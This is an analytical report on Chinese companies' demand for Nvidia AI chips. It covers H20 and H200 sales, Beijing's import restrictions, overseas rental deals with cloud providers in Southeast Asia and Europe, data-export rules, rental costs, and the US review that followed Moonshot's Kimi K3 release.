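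By the time Washington approved the H200, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Neither that report nor Tan, who describes the same pressure, gives a quota. The state also supports chipmakers directly with subsidies, such as the nearly $70 billion that Pottinger described, which can pay for factories and research. Orders to buyers guarantee customers for the chips and leave those buyers to bear any extra cost.

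### The security risks of renting

A company that rents chips has to trust the owner of the machine as well as the maker of the chip. The owner can end the company's access without a back door, and may be able to see its code, training data and model weights. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips have a mode that shields the company's data from the owner, but the company then depends on Nvidia's design, which the CAC says it distrusts.

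The US government may also be able to see what Chinese customers do on American cloud services, using its powers over the providers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in third countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence within the United States. Renting from a Malaysian or Singaporean owner reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because American agencies can also spy abroad.

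Chinese law limits what a tenant can send to a data centre abroad. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, which covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. It also needs one if, within a year, it sends ordinary personal information about more than a million people or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. Smaller transfers of personal information can require a standard contract or certification.

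These limits affect some computing tasks much more than others. A developer can train a model abroad on public web pages, books and computer code without exporting many Chinese users' records. Training it further on those users' conversations, or answering their questions from a data centre in Malaysia, could mean sending large amounts of personal information abroad. A consumer service with a hundred million Chinese users therefore has good reason to run its models in China, even if it trains them elsewhere.

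Models and methods can fall under separate rules. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun for AI companies expanding abroad, describes two overlapping systems. One requires licences for technologies on a list of restricted exports, and the other controls goods, technology and services with both civilian and military uses. The lawyers add that regulators have scrutinised core AI technology more closely since 2025 and no longer look only at changes of ownership. A company may therefore have to consider whether uploading its unpublished algorithms or weights to a foreign data centre counts as exporting technology, even though the servers' owner gains no right to them.

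Chinese companies that want to build or buy data centres abroad face further checks under State Council Order 837, which has tightened supervision of outbound investment since 1 July 2026. The law firm Zhong Lun (2026) advises companies to assess export controls and data transfers before they invest. Renting capacity from a foreign owner may avoid the investment procedure, but the rules on data and technology still apply.

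### Has Beijing restricted overseas rentals?

Beijing has restricted the purchase of American chips for use in China, but it does not appear to have restricted renting them abroad. Beijing didn't publish its orders against Nvidia's chips, so the lack of a published rule on rentals is weak evidence. But journalists quickly learned of those orders from many people, and no comparable report about rentals is known.

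Chinese companies have continued to seek Nvidia chips abroad. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training models in Southeast Asia to get access to them, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. That same month, regulators reportedly kept Nvidia chips out of ByteDance's new data centres. A year later, Chinese firms were hurrying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad, and the restrictions they feared were American, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

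Chinese officials have even defended the renting of American chips. After Washington announced the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Ministry accused it of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation between Chinese enterprises and those of other countries" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026) and threatened countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry used similar language. Neither ministry gave companies legal permission to rent, and both would probably have protested against any new American restriction, but they would hardly have called the dealings normal if the government had forbidden them.

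Beijing could restrict rentals of American chips. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites sources who said in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. If Beijing can control these employees' travel, it could also require their companies to report or end foreign rental contracts.

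This difference in treatment weakens the claim that security alone explains the import orders. A firm that rents chips is easier to spy on and to cut off than one that owns them, so a government concerned only with those dangers would restrict rentals first. Industrial policy explains the pattern better, because American chips installed in China compete with domestic ones for space in Chinese data centres, while rented chips help Chinese developers build better models than the domestic supply would allow.

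A narrower security argument can still explain part of Beijing's policy. A hidden switch that disabled chips inside China could stop services the public and the government rely on. Losing a rented cluster abroad would delay a model but leave those services running, provided they ran on chips in China. This explanation fits the 2025 guidance, which was strongest for government and security work. It fits less well with an order that keeps Nvidia chips out of all new data centres of a company known mainly for video apps.

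### What the orders say about the firms' own preferences

Orders to avoid Nvidia's chips suggest that some Chinese companies would otherwise have bought them. Regulators had little reason to demand explanations for H20 orders, or to restrict ByteDance, if the companies were already moving away from Nvidia. The government's enthusiasm for domestic chips is therefore poor evidence that the companies share it.

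Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai repeatedly placed Huawei's chips about two generations behind the international leaders. Companies still trained leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips that they accessed through partners abroad. Leading developers were also looking into renting Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. These accounts concern the most demanding work, and companies may be content with domestic chips for simpler jobs.

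Market shares inside China are weaker evidence of what firms want. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, as Deng reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026). American export limits, Beijing's orders and better domestic chips could each account for part of the expected fall. The figures also exclude chips rented abroad, so a company that buys Huawei chips for its Chinese data centres and rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia looks more committed to domestic chips than it is.

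But orders can change preferences over time. A firm that has to use Huawei's chips for some of its work is better prepared for an American cut-off, even if it would still choose Nvidia's today.

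## What Chinese firms bought when American chips were on legal sale

Chinese firms have had several chances to buy American AI chips legally since 2022, and their purchases are some of the best evidence of what they want. But a firm ends up with the smallest of four quantities: what it wants, what Washington licenses, what Beijing lets in and what Nvidia can supply. A firm that wants 50,000 chips and has an American licence for 100,000, but Beijing's permission for only 10,000, will buy 10,000, and nobody could tell from that figure that it wanted more. High sales therefore show that firms wanted the chips, but low sales could result from any of the four limits. Prices and unfilled orders help identify which one.

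### The H20 boom

Nvidia developed the H20 after Washington tightened its export limits in October 2023, and sold it in China until April 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from Epoch AI's data that Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s. The figure is approximate because Epoch AI works out unit sales from Nvidia's revenue.

In the year before October 2023, Chinese firms had bought only about 240,000 A800s and H800s, the chips Nvidia had adapted to the first American limits. Those chips were much faster than the H20, and together they equalled about 155,000 H100e. The 1.5 million H20s equalled about 224,000 H100e, spread over as much as 18 months. So firms were buying roughly the same arithmetic speed per year as before, but in about four times as many chips. H100e undervalues the H20 for inference, where ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100.

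The H20 was also cheap. TechNode (2024) cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of more than a million sales that year for over $12 billion, or about $12,000 each. Early on, distributors asked roughly 100,000 yuan for an H20, while Huawei's Ascend 910B could cost more than 120,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said the H20 cost more to make than an H100 and sold for half as much. The boom therefore shows that firms preferred the H20 when it was the cheaper chip, but not how much extra they would have paid for an American one.

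Buyers clearly cared about more than arithmetic speed. AMD's chip for the Chinese market, the MI308X, is more than four times as fast as the H20 by ChinaTalk's figures, yet Chinese firms bought only about 32,500. Tom's Hardware cites a much higher count of 160,000 AMD cards from the research firm IDC, but that is still far below IDC's count of 2.2 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's software probably explains much of the difference, though AMD may also have had fewer chips to sell.

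Beijing's disapproval of the H20 had little visible effect on sales in 2024. Regulators were reportedly quietly discouraging companies from buying the chip by September. In December, Tom's Hardware reported that the analyst Claus Aasholm estimated H20 sales were growing by 50 percent a quarter, twice the rate of the H100.

### The stop in April 2025 and the weak restart

When Washington stopped H20 sales, some of the demand probably moved to the black market. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in one quarter of 2025. The most popular was the B200, a Blackwell chip with about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100. Losing the H20 gave firms more reason to smuggle, but so did the arrival of Blackwell. The H20 had sold well because it was the best legal option, and buyers who were already breaking the rules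 could look for a better chip.

Washington reversed course that summer, but sales barely recovered. Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter that ended in July. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s could ship the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). At $12,000 each, that would have been about 170,000 to 420,000 chips. Kress said on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that actual H20 sales were about $50 million, or about 4,000 chips. During the boom, Chinese firms had bought an average of at least 250,000 a quarter.

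Kress blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China". The geopolitical issues were presumably the security summons and Beijing's private notices against the H20. Her point about competition is somewhat suspect, because Nvidia was asking Washington for permission to sell better chips and the strength of Chinese competitors helped its case.

American terms may also have held sales back. In late August, the US government had still not published a regulation to implement its 15 percent share of the proceeds, and the Institute for Progress noted that Washington had approved H20 exports "in only limited quantities". Chinese firms showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, another cut-down chip Nvidia offered in 2025, because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful ones, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan,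 2026). The same hope could have reduced demand for the H20.

Sales fell by more than 98 percent in about half a year. Domestic chips cannot have improved enough in that time to explain the fall, and Nvidia evidently thought it could get licences for far more than it sold. Either pressure from Beijing or the hope of a better chip could have cut sales that quickly. The pressure probably mattered more, because it affected companies that needed more inference chips immediately, but the $50 million figure is consistent with either explanation.

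### Washington's terms for the H200

The H200 was a better test of what Chinese firms wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as far more powerful than any other AI chip American firms sell to China, and unlike the H20, it is good for both training and inference.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, and BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January. By May it had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the Financial Times, says each company may buy up to 100,000 chips. Ten such allowances would total a million chips, which is also the Institute for Progress' estimate of the most the new rule could permit (*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026).

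The US government takes its 25 percent charge as a tariff, so Nvidia has to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them on to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The added cost and delay probably didn't put off many buyers, given the prices some Chinese firms were willing to pay on the unofficial market.

The American terms excluded every company without a licence but allowed the ten licensed companies to make very large purchases. A million H200s equal a million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than four times the combined arithmetic speed of all the H20s that China had bought.

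### Beijing's permits

Hardly any of these chips arrived at first. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that very few shipments had taken place, calling it a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia's first H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

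Beijing was mostly responsible for the delay. Each purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, which approved almost none for months. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of chips for training, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The total approved might stay below 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

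This division of work makes sense from Beijing's point of view. Domestic chips are weakest at training, so using H200s for training helps Chinese models the most and takes the least business from Chinese chipmakers.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Beijing wanted each company to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland, and regulators directed buyers to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong lacks the power supply to run the chips. For most of the allowance, the condition was therefore close to a refusal.

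Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 H200s in August, built largely for Chinese customers. By early November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, according to two people cited in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Kessler's remark in July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so if both accounts are right, nearly all of that stock arrived within four months. Whoever sent the chips there evidently expected Beijing to approve the imports. Together, they could perform more operations per second than all the foreign AI chips China had ever bought legally, which ChinaTalk puts at about 460,000 H100 equivalents.

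By then, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Their total was a few tens of thousands, compared with 600,000 in storage and American allowances of up to a million. Beijing's permits were clearly the tightest limit on the licensed companies.

Beijing's rejection of H200s also limited what Washington could gain from the sales. The United States could hardly extract concessions by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing was already turning away. It would have had more leverage if Chinese companies had persuaded their government to let the chips in.

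### Prices and orders as signs of unmet demand

Prices for American chips rose steeply on the unofficial market, which suggests that Chinese firms had not lost interest in them. One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which are still illegal to export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

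The price of H200s tripled from a year earlier, when Washington had not yet permitted any sales of them. Legalising a product normally lowers its price, because buyers no longer have to pay smugglers for their risk, so the increase suggests that demand grew much faster than the small supply of chips that reached buyers.

The evidence comes from only one person, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the price was a quote, not a confirmed sale. A university tender that month listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, well below the 750,000 yuan per chip implied by the server quote, though a server also contains other expensive parts. The unofficial price also does not show which government is responsible for the shortage, since a start-up without an American licence has to pay it because of Washington and a licensed company would pay it because of Beijing.

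Buyers were also paying these prices while Chinese firms could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, so for some work a rented chip in Malaysia is a poor substitute for one in China. A likely reason is that China limits sending users' data abroad.

Chinese firms also placed large orders for a much weaker product. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards for about $11,400 each, or over $35 billion in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers rather than large data centres, but it is among the best products the company may still sell in China. Chinese customers together ordered more than six million. One source said Nvidia could make no more than three million worldwide in 2027, and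 another said partners might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested.

Stan reports that the three companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference. Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips for that, so the orders suggest that they either can't get enough of those chips or don't like them. Attitudes to cut-down products had also changed since 2025, because the hope of something better had faded and computing power was still scarce.

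Chinese firms surely want fewer than six million cards, however. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs, especially if it can cancel the rest cheaply. If every customer had done that, true demand would be about 600,000 cards. That would still be nearly $7 billion of demand for a product that Beijing might block, as it blocked a similar card in September 2025.

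### What sales figures cannot separate

The four limits also affect one another. A company that expects Beijing to refuse an import may never place the order, and Nvidia then mistakes a political obstacle for weak demand. Conversely, a firm content with Huawei's chips might tell Nvidia that the Chinese regulator is the problem, because that is easy and keeps the supplier friendly. Nvidia's sales would look the same in both cases.

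Waiting causes a similar difficulty. A firm that skips the H20 because it expects the H200 within months wants American chips as much as one that buys immediately. If Beijing tells the firm to wait in the hope of a better American offer, no one can tell from quarterly figures whether the firm is following its own strategy or the government's.

Sales inside China are also weak evidence of whether firms prefer to buy or rent chips. A company that already trains its models on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may need few H200s at home, so its low purchases could be a result of heavy use of American chips abroad. ByteDance fits this description at least partly, since it has trained models in Southeast Asia.

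The most reliable evidence shows only that Chinese firms have bought American chips in very large numbers when the chips were cheap and legal and neither government firmly opposed the sale. The H20 in 2024 is the clearest case. That was two years ago, and domestic chips have improved since, so it does not prove that firms would choose the same way today. The high prices and large orders of autumn 2026 are more recent, but chips were generally scarce then, and firms might have taken almost any they could get.

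### The $2.4 billion quarter and the halt

In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the quarter to 25 October included no revenue from data-centre chips in China. On 17 November it disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in that quarter.

Nvidia did not give the number of chips, and its price for Chinese buyers is not public, but reported market prices allow a rough estimate. The unofficial quote of 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server is about $900,000, or $112,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 21,000 chips. This estimate is almost certainly too low, because the quote includes a black-market markup that Nvidia does not receive, so the table repeats the calculation with two lower prices.

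| Price used | Dollars per chip | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial server quote, October 2026 | 112,500 | about 21,000 |
| University tender, October 2026 | 65,600 | about 37,000 |
| Unofficial server price a year earlier | 37,500 | about 64,000 |

Even the lowest of these prices probably includes a markup, and both server prices cover parts other than the chips. The real number of chips could therefore exceed 64,000. It would reach 100,000 if Nvidia charged $24,000 per chip, twice the forecast price of an H20. The deliveries reported to Reuters, about 10,000 chips to each of several companies, are consistent with a total in the tens of thousands.

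Most of the Hong Kong stockpile cannot be part of the $2.4 billion. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips for that sum, it would have received $4,000 each, a third of the price of the much weaker H20. Nvidia or its partners must still have owned most of the chips, or sold them in a way that did not yet count as revenue.

The sales made up only about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, but they were substantial compared with its earlier sales to China. During the H20 boom, 250,000 chips a quarter at $12,000 each would have brought in about $3 billion. Kessler's description of the sales as "trivial" was fair in July but no longer accurate in the autumn.

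"We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," Kress said on the same earnings call, according to AsiaOne. She had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before. Her statement was much stronger evidence that sales had stopped than China's absence from the forecast, which meant little by itself because Nvidia had also left China out in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

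Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is the most likely explanation, since Nvidia had no reason to add to a stockpile that was not moving. A shortage of chips is an unlikely cause, because hundreds of thousands of finished H200s were already in Hong Kong. Weak demand also seems unlikely, given the prices firms were paying two weeks earlier. American politics may have played a part too. Huang had been the main advocate of the sales in Washington, and the US government was about to tighten its rules on computing power for Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule took effect two days after Kress spoke, when renting had become the main legal way for a Chinese firm to add Nvidia data-centre chips.

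## Renting American chips in data centres outside China

Until November 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing did much to stop Chinese firms from renting American chips abroad, so rentals are better evidence of what those firms want than imports are. Since February 2025 ByteDance has rented Nvidia H100s from Aolani, a neocloud founded in Singapore, according to ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026). By October 2026 Tencent had leased about 100,000 chips from the American cloud company Oracle.

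### How a lease works

The best-documented lease is in Glomfjord, Norway, where the British neocloud Nscale owns the chips. Nscale had to publish financial records because it plans to list its shares in New York. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) combines those records with Financial Times reporting. Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, contracted with an Nscale company for cloud services. Nscale borrowed $105 million to pay for 2,304 B200 chips, or about $46,000 per chip. The loan agreement refers to Spring's contract, presumably because the lenders expected Nscale to repay them from the rent.

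The export rules did not cover the lease, because Nvidia's chips went to a British company in Norway and ByteDance's subsidiary only used them remotely. BIS could have attached conditions about tenants when it licensed chip exports to foreign data centres, as Tan points out, but it had not done so.

In some leases a third company owns the building. Megaspeed, the Singaporean neocloud suspected of diverting chips to China, set up data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). At least some of its chips were in buildings owned by Bridge Data Centres, which expelled Megaspeed in April 2026, as ServerNews reports. A building's owner can therefore interrupt a Chinese firm's computing without a government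 order.

Chip owners can become very dependent on their Chinese tenants. Spring brought in about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue in 2025. Nscale's largest customer, which it has not named, still provided 52 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, when the company lost $1.02 billion. Nscale warned investors that losing one of its top customers would hurt its business. It has nevertheless sought more business from Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* describes deals at various stages with Tencent, ByteDance and others, including one to rent Tencent about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia.

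Nvidia has a financial interest in these rentals beyond selling the chips. It has invested in Nscale. In September 2026 it also signed an agreement with Aolani that includes revenue sharing and credit support, according to the company press release *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Nvidia and its partners would lose income if Washington barred Chinese firms from renting the chips.

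### The main deals

Tencent's agreement with Oracle is the largest with a published number of chips. Dina (2026), in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, relays a Financial Times report that the five-year lease is worth about $7 billion and that Tencent is paying about 30 percent of it upfront. The chips are in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. The table compares this lease with the other main cases.

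| Tenant and owner | Place | Chips | Value | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, from Oracle | Southeast Asia | about 100,000, type not public | about $7 billion | training, then inference | Dina |
| Tencent, from Datasection | Japan | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | not public | Tan |
| ByteDance, from Aolani | Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s | not public | not public | ServerNews |
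| ByteDance, from Oracle | Johor, Malaysia | not public | not public | not public | ChinaTalk |
| ByteDance, from Nscale | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200s | about $24 million in 2025 | not public | Dina |
| INF Tech, owner not public | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | not public | training for finance and science | Tan |
| Alibaba, owner not public | Southeast Asia | not public | not public | training language models | Tan |

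Tencent's lease with Oracle covers about as many chips as the American licence that lets it buy H200s. By August, Beijing had let in only a tenth of those H200s. Tencent may therefore have rented because it could not import the rest, so the lease does not prove that it prefers renting to owning.

The lease is better evidence that Tencent wants American chips in addition to any domestic ones it can get. Tencent has invested in Enflame, a Chinese chipmaker, so it has its own reasons to buy from domestic suppliers. It still committed $7 billion to Oracle, including about $2.1 billion in advance, when its AI spending had already made its cash flow negative. Tencent probably would not have paid so much upfront if it expected Washington to end the arrangement within a year or two, unless the contract provided for a refund.

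Some of these figures are probably for planned chips, not installed ones. Aolani said in September 2026 that 22,000 additional chips, due in early 2027, would bring its total to just over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 from all its earlier projects, fewer than the 36,000 B200s it had reportedly agreed to provide to ByteDance alone. Either the ByteDance installation was incomplete or the two counts cover different things. For Tencent's deal in Japan, ServerNews mentions tens of thousands of B200s and B300s, while Tan gives 15,000 B200s.

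In October Aolani nonetheless signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, which would take it from about 80 megawatts to as much as 580, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At Aolani's own figure of 100 megawatts for 48,000 chips, 580 megawatts would be enough for roughly 280,000. But letters of intent are easy to abandon, and Aolani described its future customers only as global hyperscalers and AI companies.

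INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is a much smaller case. Its 2,300 Blackwells have about the arithmetic speed of 5,750 H100s. Tan considers them sufficient for adapting a leading model but far too few for training a new one. Still, the case shows that companies without Tencent's money could rent chips too.

### How typical the known deals are

Nobody outside the industry knows what share of rentals these cases represent. They became public for different reasons, such as a leak to a newspaper or a landlord's plan to sell shares. Even then, the tenant can be hard to identify. Nscale did not name ByteDance in its prospectus, and only the Financial Times connected Spring to its parent.

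Large deals probably leak more often, because more lawyers, bankers and engineers know about them. The known cases may therefore be larger than the typical rental, and many small ones may be missing. ChinaTalk calls Chinese firms' use of neoclouds the least understood part of the subject. It reports many stories of persistent requests from Chinese customers, but it is unknown how many neoclouds accepted. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served firms based in China, and none would answer.

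Tan adds that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. That shows interest beyond the big internet companies, though some of the eleven may never have obtained access.

The cases are also weak evidence of how firms would choose between American and domestic chips abroad, because firms rarely have that choice. Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export, according to Tan. A firm that needs a large cluster in Malaysia has to rent American chips or go without. ByteDance would also need computing power abroad even if it could buy every Nvidia chip it wanted in China, because TikTok has hundreds of millions of users outside the country. Some of its rentals may serve those users rather than replace chips in China.

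### Why firms rent in third countries

Chinese firms could also legally rent chips in the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens, but there is little public information about it. The known deals are nearly all in Asia or Europe.

Fear of export controls cannot easily explain the pattern, because BIS has less power over rentals in the United States than abroad. Selling chips to an American company in the United States is not an export, even if the company later rents them to a Chinese customer. A firm worried only about BIS would therefore have had reason to rent chips in Virginia rather than Malaysia.

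Tan's explanation, that Chinese firms want to avoid American surveillance, is more plausible but does not fit every deal. Tencent rents in Southeast Asia from Oracle, an American provider, so it is still exposed to surveillance. A firm concerned mainly about surveillance would choose an Asian owner, as ByteDance did with Aolani. Tencent apparently decided that access to 100,000 chips was worth the risk.

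Politics and available space probably also affect where Chinese firms rent chips. A Chinese company with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in an American data centre would be an obvious target for Congress. Large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where governments welcome the business.

### What firms run abroad, and whether distance matters

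The most commonly reported use of the rented chips is training, as with Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia. Tencent's executives said new computing power would go first to training larger versions of Hunyuan, the company's language model, and then to running them. Tencent's cloud business could later rent some of the computing power to customers.

China's data rules keep most inference for Chinese users in China, but inference for foreign users can run anywhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot approached European data centres in autumn 2026, mainly for inference capacity, though it also asked about training clusters. Moonshot may have focused on inference because it has customers abroad.

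ChinaTalk argued that Chinese firms probably can't use overseas chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances. A reader replied that the rules on exporting data were the bigger obstacle, and was probably right. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, often within seconds, but they do so over cables inside the data centre. The engineers in China only send instructions and check progress, so a delay of some 40 milliseconds between Shanghai and Singapore makes no difference.

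Moving the data is also manageable. Suppose a firm trains a model on 15 trillion tokens of text, which is 60 terabytes at about four bytes per token. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry that in about 13 hours. A finished model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take less than 40 minutes to download. Large collections of video would take much longer, but the firm has to send them only once.

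If a firm split one training run between China and Malaysia, the distance would leave the chips waiting for data much of the time. A firm therefore can't simply combine its own chips at home with rented chips abroad into one large cluster. It has to train its biggest models in one place, and the best chips it can legally use are abroad.

### What renting costs

Tencent's lease with Oracle comes to $70,000 per chip over five years, or about $1.60 an hour if all the chips are available from the start. The deal in Japan comes to $80,000 per chip, but its length is not public. The hourly price would be $1.83 over five years or $3.04 over three.

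Smaller tenants may pay more than Tencent. Spring's $24 million for 2025 works out to at least $2.15 per chip-hour, if all of it was for Nscale's chips in Norway and those chips started running after Nscale first signed its loan on 12 June 2025. Tencent may have got a lower price because it rented far more chips and paid a large share in advance.

Blackwell chips cost much more to rent inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents that Bloomberg obtained for a deal in August 2026. They show Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg estimates that this is about 350 percent above the American rate, at which the same servers would cost about $14.4 million. The owner, a drone distributor, had bought the servers from a company that mainly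 sold alcoholic drinks, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export licence. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner.

If the documents are genuine, Moonshot was willing to pay about four and a half times the American price to have the chips in China. It may have needed them for data it couldn't send abroad, or found too little capacity elsewhere. Either way, overseas rentals do not seem to meet all of the demand for American chips.

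No comparable rental prices for domestic chips are available, so this rough comparison uses an old sale price. When the H20 was new, Huawei's Ascend 910B could cost more than 120,000 yuan, or about $17,000. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910B equals about a third of an H100e, so the price was about $50,000 per H100e. Spread over four years, that is $12,500 a year, excluding the building, electricity and the rest of the server.

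Tencent pays Oracle $14,000 per chip each year, which presumably covers the building and servers. The Financial Times described the chips as unavailable in China, which suggests they are Blackwells. If they are B200s, which are 2.5 times as fast as an H100, Tencent pays about $5,600 a year per H100-equivalent, less than half the cost of the Huawei chip alone. If they are H200s, it pays $14,000 per H100-equivalent, and the advantage over the 910B could disappear.

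In the earlier model, domestic computing power costs k times as much as renting, and the B200 case gives a k of at least 2.2. That estimate uses the price of the 910B, an old chip, during an acute shortage. Newer domestic chips could lower k considerably, while weaker software and lower real performance would raise it.

### Kimi K3 and the review of August 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download it, as Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so American officials asked how Moonshot had obtained enough computing power.

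On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. He also accused the company of distillation, or training its K3 model on the output of a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Chow reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's output, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made it possible.

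The claim about chips combines two different ways of getting access to them. Acquiring the servers without a licence would break American export rules and, as Ferreira (2026) points out in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, would also evade China's import controls. Renting GB300s from an owner in Thailand was legal. Kratsios' statement does not specify how many chips Moonshot used or which of them trained K3. A restriction on rentals could have prevented or delayed the training if it took place mainly in Thailand, but if Moonshot used illegally acquired servers, only better enforcement against smuggling would have helped.

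Moonshot evidently wanted more chips than it had. Within a week of the accusation, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) cited a report by The Information that the company was seeking more Blackwells for a much larger successor. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot later arranged a $150 million rental in Indonesia but abandoned it after the November 2026 rule.

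A few days after Kratsios' post, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI firms get access to Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that officials were drawing up two lists of countries, one of those with black markets that send restricted chips into China and one of those where Chinese firms used the chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because those firms were breaking no law.

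The review also exposed disagreement within the administration. Some officials had long wanted to restrict remote access, but the Commerce Department had shelved several draft rules, including one that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the department.

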